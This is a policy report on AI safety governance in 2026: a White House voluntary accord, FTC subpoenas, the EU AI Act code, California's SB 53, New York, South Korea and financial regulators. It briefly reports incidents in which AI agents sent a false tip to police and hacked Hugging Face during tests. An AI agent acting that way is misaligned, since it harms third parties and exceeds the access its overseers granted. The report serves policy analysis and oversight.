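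Nvidia may have the most to change. Its 2025 framework had no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting deployment, according to METR's comparison. If Nvidia names an auditor and adopts standards for its controls by the end of January, the accord will probably be part of the reason. A similar announcement from Anthropic would be weaker evidence of the accord's effect, because Anthropic was already moving in that direction.

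The December dates make the accord slightly easier to check. Outsiders can verify that a company has hired an auditor if it names the firm, but they can't judge "minimum internal standards" that a company writes for itself and keeps private. When the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor the companies, it did not answer directly. Yet when Anthropic disclosed, ten days after signing the voluntary accord, that its agents had sent a false tip to a police website, the White House told it that notifying the government was "not optional". This could reasonably leave a signatory unsure which of the government's other expectations are voluntary.

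### How consumer-protection law could enforce a promise

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no penalties. But Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that misdescribes its safety work can break that law even if no law required the work.

Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out the three-part test the FTC uses for deception. There must be a statement, omission or practice, it must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, and it must be material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision.

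Suppose a developer sells an AI agent to small businesses and says on its website that an independent auditor has confirmed that the agent's controls work, when no auditor has looked at them. This is a factual claim that a reasonable shop owner would believe, and its truth would matter to an owner deciding whether to give the agent access to the shop's accounts. The FTC would have a good case, even though the developer had no legal duty to hire an auditor.

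The case would be much weaker if the website said only that the developer believes in independent audits. The promise to "aim" for a board meeting has the same weakness. A developer could also argue that few customers had heard of the accord when they bought its product.

Deception law also does little for people who never dealt with the company. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, misleading advertising was not the main problem, so the FTC would probably have to argue that the conduct was unfair. That requires a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, once wanted to keep the agency's power over unfair conduct narrow. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson opposed the original order against Rytr in 2024 because it punished a developer for what other people might do with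 a general-purpose tool. But in September 2026 Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and those agents hack someone.

### Where the FTC's inquiry stands

The FTC confirmed on 30 September, a day after the accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the inquiry had been under way for months. In mid-October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for information.

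Each FTC demand was more than 50 pages long. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the FTC wants records of safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC could use these records to compare what a company told customers with what its engineers knew, a comparison that outside researchers who score public documents cannot make. The FTC also planned to question executives under oath. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October, and that the company warned the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

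At the start of October, the commission had not said whether it had found any violation. Since then, it has publicly demanded evidence but announced no charges. An ongoing investigation can still change how a company behaves, because lawyers tell staff to preserve records, check old safety claims and review new ones more carefully.

The inquiry fits awkwardly with the rest of the administration's agenda. In the AI Action Plan, the administration had told the FTC to go easier on AI companies. After dropping the Rytr order, however, the commission said it would still pursue those that deceive consumers about what their products can do (Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the December meeting, so he helped set dates for promises that his agency might later have to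 enforce. He will know exactly what the companies agreed to, but he may be reluctant to declare that an accord the president calls "almost like a constitution" has failed.

States can also take enforcement action against AI companies, alongside the FTC. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over alleged violations of consumer-protection law. A company that satisfies the White House can still face legal action from a state that judges its safety claims more strictly.

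### Self-policing, capture and flexibility

David Robinson, who had recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". He said companies now release new generations of models weeks apart, so an audit with no deadline could easily describe a model that customers no longer use. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the voluntary commitments of 2023 were more specific than the accord about tests and transparency reports. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, worried that companies could pressure the evaluators they hire.

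AI Central makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the accord could eventually demand too much of the wrong companies. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". If Congress did, the six would have helped write rules they already met, while smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights would have to pay for new teams and auditors. This is called regulatory capture. The signatories' promise to set standards together also raises antitrust concerns, and Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

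The capture argument is a reasonable warning about a future law, though Congress could exempt small companies, as it often does. It describes the accord poorly, because the accord costs small developers nothing. The calls that shortened the June order are better evidence of industry influence. In those calls, powerful executives persuaded the government to ask less of them, and the government gave up 60 days in which it might have found and repaired vulnerabilities.

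Supporters of the accord think the government would do worse if it wrote detailed rules. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. National Law Review argues that developers know more about their models than officials do. It adds that a rule prescribing a particular safeguard may be obsolete within a year, whereas a duty to have working controls and let an outsider test them would last longer. The accord also developed quickly, from a one-page statement to a set of dates in about nine weeks.

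The speed at which AI changes is a good reason to let companies choose their tests, but it gives little reason to let them choose their own auditor or keep the results secret. Audits had no measurable effect on accidents in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, where companies that did badly faced few consequences.

American and foreign carmakers offer a more encouraging precedent. Twenty manufacturers voluntarily promised to put automatic emergency braking on nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sold in the United States. They have now met the final target, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Stellantis, the last to finish, reported in a public government docket that it had installed the system on all its vehicles in the heaviest class over the final year.

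The carmakers had an easier job because a car either has the brakes or does not, and buyers want them. But their promise also included a numerical target, a deadline and a public place to report the result. The AI companies could copy the public reporting by naming their auditors in January and publishing what the auditors were allowed to examine.

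## How do voluntary promises become reporting duties and law?

A voluntary promise usually becomes law when legislators require every large company to adopt a practice that leading companies already follow. This has happened with published safety frameworks. Anthropic wrote the first one in September 2023, 16 companies promised in Seoul the next year to publish their own, and the European Union and California now have laws that rely on them. Authorities can fine companies that break these laws. But lawmakers left out some of what the companies had promised. For example, California's law does not require a developer to stop when it cannot make a model safe.

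### How the wording changed

Capability thresholds are the core of a framework, and the wording on them has changed at each step. In Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company could decide how precise to make its thresholds.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is stricter. Under its Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, companies define tiers of risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and they must include at least one "that has not been reached by the model", so a company must always define the next level of risk before its model reaches it.

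California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Section 22757.12 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk, but the thresholds don't have to be measurable.

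| | Seoul commitments | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Companies that signed | Companies that signed; others must satisfy the AI Act in another way | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million |
| Thresholds | Chosen by the company | Chosen by the company, but measurable and set in advance | Chosen by the company |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Decide whether to proceed using criteria set in advance | Review the safeguards when deciding whether to deploy |
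| Who sees the framework | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public may get only a summary | The public, with some redactions |
| Largest fine | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

The EU code gives officials more information than the Seoul commitments did, but it may give the public less. This may explain how the French developer Mistral could sign the code and still have no published framework in June 2026.

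### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models, which could cause what the Act calls "systemic risk", must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

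*Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of frontier AI rules, describes the duties for advanced models as broadly worded. The code supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses is still bound by the duties and has to show in some other way that it complies.

The part of the code that covers advanced models, copied in Future of Life Institute's *Safety and Security Chapter*, adds several duties to the Seoul promises. A company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must also explain whether advice from governments or other outsiders affects its decision to go ahead. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and record any later changes and the reasons for them.

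Companies still choose how much risk to accept, but they have to choose in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this stops them from relaxing their standards just before a launch. They could still set lenient risk tiers from the start or loosen them well before a launch.

The code's drafters and the industry argued most about outside testing. The Seoul commitments had left this optional, but according to CSIS the final code requires independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical safeguards, said companies should not "grade their own homework". Companies said that requiring outside testing went beyond the Act.

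The experts who led the drafting assumed the duties for advanced models would apply to about five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and wanted the Commission to raise it or find a better test. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and to recruit as aggressively as the British testing institute. Without enough specialists, officials would receive detailed frameworks they could not judge.

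### What California requires

SB 53 is California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have put duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and legislators based SB 53 on it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as "very light-touch".

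The law applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must cover ten topics, including security for model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. With each new model, they must publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

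California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Neither the Seoul commitments nor most earlier promises could be enforced this way. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives California a more direct remedy than ordinary consumer-protection law, because the attorney general does not have to show that a statement was likely to mislead a customer.

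The legislation still leaves a lot to the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

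Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue writes in its framework that it will retest every model every three months, then skips a test to save money. Under the Seoul commitments, it would risk only harm to its reputation. In California, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue. If the missed test also broke the EU's rules on assessing risk, the maximum fine would be 3% of its revenue, or $600 million.

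If the framework instead says that the company "may retest models as appropriate", the attorney general would have trouble proving any violation. A developer can also legally weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has not yet taken effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Most of the changes brought the act closer to SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It now uses SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

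The amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. New York is stricter than California in other respects. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But CSIS notes that legislators removed the protections for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely to know that a company has ignored its framework.

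Illinois has since enacted a similar law, Senate Bill 315. Unlike California and New York, it requires developers to use outside evaluators.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, 20 months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit. It covers the safety of high-performance AI, "high-impact" AI in sensitive uses, and openness about AI-generated content. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* places the duties for high-performance systems in Article 32. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to incidents. They must report the results to the science ministry, but the Act does not require a public framework with thresholds like the ones companies promised in Seoul.

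*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials considered the country's rules the world's first legal safety duties for frontier AI. They were first only among individual countries, since the EU's duties had already applied for over five months and California's for three weeks.

The Korean penalties are small. Fines go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for violations that include refusing an inspection or ignoring an order to correct a problem, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The government has also put off most fines and investigations for at least a year, though the US International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. In the meantime, the ministry runs a help desk and has issued guidelines, including one on advanced AI safety.

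| Law | Applies from | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | In force, with most fines deferred for at least a year |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Signed and amended, but not yet in force |

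### The G7's code and the OECD's questionnaire

Governments can also make a promise easier to check without turning it into law. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of talks that Japan had started in Hiroshima and lists 11 actions, such as testing for risks throughout a model's life, publishing its abilities and limits, and labelling AI-generated content. At first, companies had no standard way to show what they had done to follow the code.

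The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, created a voluntary reporting framework for AI companies in February 2025. Participating companies answer the same questions in seven areas, including how they find and reduce risks, who is responsible and how they handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify or grade them.

Twenty organizations answered in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT, and some much smaller firms. The OECD's analysis found that large technology companies generally had more developed practices than the others, and that few of the others used technical labels such as watermarks. Large companies have more staff to write polished answers, so some of the difference may be in the reporting.

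The questionnaire's common questions make companies easier to compare than the Seoul commitments did, since each Seoul signatory designed its own document. But a company can take part without setting a threshold or saying when it would stop, so the questionnaire is more useful for learning what companies do than for finding out whether any has broken a promise.

### What companies changed once the duties applied

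Most of the relevant companies signed the EU code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, because it thought the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, so it may have objected more to what the EU wanted in a framework than to having one.

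Signing affected what companies told officials. The Commission says that in the year before it could impose fines, its AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. Outsiders can't tell how much the companies improved, because the talks were private.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under the new laws, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Having a separate document is practical because a legal document has to cover the topics that legislators chose. But it also means that a company could keep its more ambitious promises in a document that is harder for the attorney general to enforce. California's ban on misleading statements limits this tactic somewhat, because the ban covers anything a developer claims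 about managing catastrophic risk.

SB 53 probably covers more companies than CSIS calculated. Using public estimates of computing power, CSIS found that in practice the law would apply only to OpenAI and xAI, which developed the three models that Epoch AI, a research group, had placed above 10^26 operations by May 2026. But outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company has used, and Anthropic's new document indicates that it believes it has legal duties to meet.

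Some companies were slow to comply even with a simple duty, the EU's requirement to publish a summary of training material. It took effect in August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. A year later, more than 30 companies had neither published a detailed summary nor joined the informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Older models may account for part of this, but it still suggests that companies don't always follow a rule as soon as it applies.

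### Which incidents companies have to report

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in California's SB 53, which requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

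Pho (2026) reports that SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, called this a mistake. The EU's list of serious incidents is broader and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies that follow the EU's code of practice must report within five days.

OpenAI then asked California for a stronger law. It had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026 it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. The requirement would apply to the kind of incident OpenAI had just caused. The proposal is specific enough for legislators to use, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in looking responsible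 after such an incident.

Nobody outside the state government and the companies can yet tell how many incidents developers have reported in California, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined information. A low total could mean that models are safe, that companies are not reporting, or that few events meet the definition.

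### The first enforcement

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer at a firm that represents AI providers, gives the date as 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives it as 29 August. One set of requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to the companies that had not published summaries of their training material.

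The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October it became clear that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had asked them about the summer's break-ins after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The power to demand more information is a clear advantage of law over a voluntary promise. When Google was slow to explain who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, British ministers could only say that they expected companies to honour their agreements.

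The European Commission can demand access to a model, require safer practices and impose fines. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that "in extreme cases" it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

It is less certain whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, and legal experts disagree. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models offered on the European market, while the break-ins happened during the companies' own tests. Companies that signed the code accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. That helps the Commission's case against them, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

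A request for information is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules yet. It prefers to start with informal talks and use its formal powers if those fail. Critics think it has been too slow. In July, an association of small European technology companies complained that Europe had met the first autonomous break-in with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission could not yet fine model providers then, but it could have commented.

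California does not appear to have fined a developer under SB 53 either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law, describes basic decisions the state still has to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. On that view, a year without fines is not a failure as long as the state learns from the documents it receives.

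### Did the promises prepare the ground for law or delay it?

The summits did not start these laws. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, after more than two years of work, and Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. But the voluntary frameworks influenced the details. In SB 53, California's legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient". They used the existing frameworks to show that the practice was workable, and justified making it compulsory by pointing to the uneven reporting.

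It is harder to say how much of this influence came from Seoul. CSIS argues that the rules developed together because many of the same people worked on them. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and the report that led to SB 53. The 10^26 threshold came from Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. The Seoul summit probably made a legal requirement easier to pass by spreading frameworks to more companies, but lawmakers could have copied the idea without the summit.

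There is little direct evidence that voluntary promises delayed legislation. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four months after the Seoul summit, but in his veto message he criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and did not argue that voluntary promises made a law unnecessary. Britain is a more likely example because it still has no frontier AI law, but its wish to attract AI investment could explain that just as well.

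The claim that companies shaped the rules in their own favour is much better supported. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. To influence the debate, Anthropic had meanwhile published its own proposal for a transparency law. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" passed.

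Supporters of these laws see some merit in this approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that copies what the best companies do can also force the others to catch up. And companies have not gotten what they wanted everywhere. Illinois kept its requirement for outside evaluators, and the EU code has one with exceptions.

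But a law modelled on existing practice will also have the same gaps. Most companies' promises concentrated on preventing catastrophes, so SB 53 did not cover a real break-in that was far less serious. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Legislators would have to widen the definition of an incident on their own initiative.

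## How do national agendas reach banks, hospitals and public services?

California's and the EU's rules for frontier AI apply to the companies that train the largest models. A bank or hospital that only uses those models is more likely to hear about its government's AI agenda from a sector regulator, usually as advice on how existing rules apply to AI. In Britain this advice created few new duties. Singapore's financial regulator has since written detailed expectations specific to AI, and the European Central Bank (ECB) has given large banks a deadline for strengthening their defences against attackers who use AI. Public bodies must also decide which AI tools to buy and how their staff may use them, often with little help.

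### Britain's five principles

The British government published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit. Donelan (2023) told Parliament in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* that regulators would apply the white paper's five principles using their knowledge of their sectors. The principles are broad enough to cover almost any product, including a bank's AI loan assistant.

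| Principle | What a bank might ask about its loan assistant |
|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Does it quote the right interest rates, and can a hostile user make it reveal account details? |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | Do customers know they are talking to a machine, and can staff explain its answers? |
| Fairness | Does it steer some groups of customers towards worse loans? |
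| Accountability and governance | Which executive answers for it? |
| Contestability and redress | How does a customer challenge a wrong answer, and who puts it right? |

The principles had no legal force of their own, so regulators could punish firms only under existing powers. The government did not say which regulators should apply the principles. It encouraged all regulators to consider how the principles fitted their work, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

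Ministers had favoured this approach since 2018. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, the government promised in its 2021 AI strategy to review two alternatives: removing some existing rules, or adding new ones covering every sector. It also admitted that separate regulators might contradict each other or make overlapping demands. The following year it asked regulators to focus on high risks and to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new obligations.

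### What ministers asked regulators to publish

In February 2024 Donelan and other ministers wrote to 13 regulators, including the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the medicines regulator, according to LexBlog's *Background*. They asked each to publish an update by 30 April. Each update had to cover the steps the regulator was taking, the AI risks in its sector, and how its current expertise compared with what it needed, according to the government's page *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI*. The trade association techUK counted 12 published plans at the deadline.

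The government also set aside £10 million that February to build regulators' AI skills. Split equally among the 13, this would have been about £770,000 each, roughly 1% of the AI Security Institute's current annual budget.

In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the business secretary, Peter Kyle, later asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year. Yearly reports make it harder for a regulator to neglect its plan, but having to show how it has helped innovation may also make it more reluctant to impose expensive safeguards.

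### How the financial regulators answered

*The Bank and the PRA's response to DSIT/HMT* (2024), published by the Bank of England on 22 April, describes work that the Bank and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), were already doing to understand how financial firms use AI. The FCA, which supervises how firms treat their customers, replied on the same day and matched the five principles with rules it already enforced. For fairness, these included its Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. Neither regulator introduced a separate rulebook for AI.

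A bank's compliance staff therefore had to check AI projects against existing rules on customers, data, outside suppliers and computer models. The bank had no new form to file or licence to apply for.

Some of those rules were becoming stricter anyway. The PRA's principles on model risk took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must list their models, grade them by risk and have independent staff check them. A machine-learning system that scores borrowers can count as a model. The PRA consulted on the principles in 2022 and published them in 2023, so neither the Bletchley summit nor the ministers' letters prompted them.

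### One executive's responsibility, from principle to penalty

The accountability principle reaches British banks through the Senior Managers Regime, which Parliament created after the 2008 financial crisis and which has applied to banks since March 2016. Regulators must approve the people who hold a bank's most senior jobs. Each of them has a written statement of responsibilities, which makes it harder to claim after a failure that a committee was responsible.

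Suppose the bank wants to launch its loan assistant. The chief risk officer oversees the controls, while the executive in charge of operations is normally responsible for technology. The operations chief must take reasonable steps to stop the bank from breaking the rules in that area, but doesn't need to understand how the model works internally. They might refuse to approve the launch until staff have tested the assistant's answers on interest rates, and insist that the supplier report faults promptly. The project team then runs the tests, and the bank's lawyers write the reporting duty into the supplier's contract.

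If the assistant later misleads thousands of customers, the regulator can ask for the records of those decisions. It can fine the executive personally or ban them from such jobs if it finds they did not do enough.

Regulators have used this power after a computer failure that did not involve AI. When TSB moved its customers to a new banking system in 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main IT supplier properly. An executive who accepts an AI developer's assurances without checking them could face a similar penalty.

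The Bank and the FCA had also asked firms in October 2022 whether regulators should create a senior-manager responsibility for AI. Most respondents thought existing arrangements were sufficient, according to a summary the regulators published a week before the Bletchley summit. Firms have an interest in avoiding a new requirement, but a separate AI manager could give the executives who run lending or customer service an excuse to stop paying attention to AI.

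The House of Commons Treasury Committee was less satisfied with the existing rules. In January 2026 it criticized the financial authorities' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm.

### What the medicines regulator and the NHS ask for

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also relied mainly on existing law in its April 2024 response. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients is generally a medical device, so its maker has to meet safety requirements before selling it. The MHRA acknowledged that many AI products were in the lowest-risk class, where makers largely certify their own products, and planned to move some of them into classes that require independent assessment. It was also preparing the AI Airlock, a trial in which the makers of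 a few AI devices work through difficult regulatory questions with officials.

Most of these duties fall on the manufacturer, but English hospitals have their own under an NHS safety standard for health software that predates the white paper. Each hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, a qualified clinician who oversees a log of what could go wrong and how the hospital will prevent it.

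If the hospital wants AI to summarize consultations, this officer might record the danger that a summary leaves out an allergy, and require doctors to check each summary before it enters the patient's record. The national agenda gives the hospital a reason to try the tool, but the safety standard, which is older, determines who has to check it. In its April 2025 guidance on such tools, NHS England told hospitals to follow this standard and warned that products using generative AI to summarize would probably count as medical devices.

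### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, also started with broad principles. It published them in 2018 to cover fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in financial firms' use of AI. MAS reviewed banks' use of AI in 2024 and proposed new guidelines in November 2025, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). The guidelines are meant to complement the 2018 principles, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

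MAS also worked out the practical details with 24 banks, insurers and other companies. In March 2026 it published the resulting toolkit, which covers older forms of AI as well as generative AI and agents (Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026)). It issued the final guidelines on 7 October.

The guidelines apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that each institution must keep an inventory of the AI it uses. The loan assistant's entry would include its approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it. Staff would then assess how much harm a poor answer could do and how freely the system can act. An assistant that explains loan terms needs fewer controls than one that decides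 who gets a loan. MAS wants firms to check the second kind carefully for discrimination.

When firms asked during the consultation whether a basic policy would ever be enough, MAS said it would for low-risk work such as proofreading emails or summarizing internal meetings, where a firm might simply forbid staff to enter clients' information. It also said firms need not set up an AI committee if their existing structures provide adequate oversight. These answers should spare small firms a lot of paperwork, although staff could describe a risky project as minor to avoid the stricter controls.

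A bank remains accountable for the AI it buys. If it can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. This advice is sensible for a bank with one chatbot, but much harder to follow for a bank that has built dozens of products on the same developer's model, unless it has arranged an alternative in advance.

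According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations on oversight, inventories and risk assessment apply from 7 October 2027, and those on testing, monitoring and staff skills apply a year later. MAS will by then have taken ten years to move from its first principles to the full set of expectations. It plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for AI agents, which some banks will be using well before then.

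MAS guidelines are not law, and a firm that ignores them does not automatically face a fine. But MAS can consider whether a firm follows them when it judges how risky the firm is, so a bank has good reason to treat them as more than advice.

### The ECB's October deadline

The ECB moved much faster on the narrower problem of AI-enabled cyber threats. On 7 July 2026 it wrote to the chief executives of the 110 banks it supervises directly, including Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas and Santander, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) gave the banks until 31 October to submit their defence plans.

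Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, was mainly concerned about how quickly new AI models can find software flaws and write working attacks, which leaves banks much less time to repair a flaw before someone exploits it. Anthropic's Mythos was one of the models that worried regulators. Euro zone banks did not have access to it at the time, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to draw up plans against AI attacks*, so they had to prepare for a tool they could not try on their own systems.

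Each plan had to set out specific measures, with resources, responsibilities and a timetable. Buch wanted banks to begin by protecting systems connected to the internet, repairing flaws faster, improving monitoring and checking whether their IT suppliers were ready. Over the longer term, she wanted them to replace outdated technology and get better at recovering from attacks. She also wanted directors to consider whether their bank had enough money and staff to do this.

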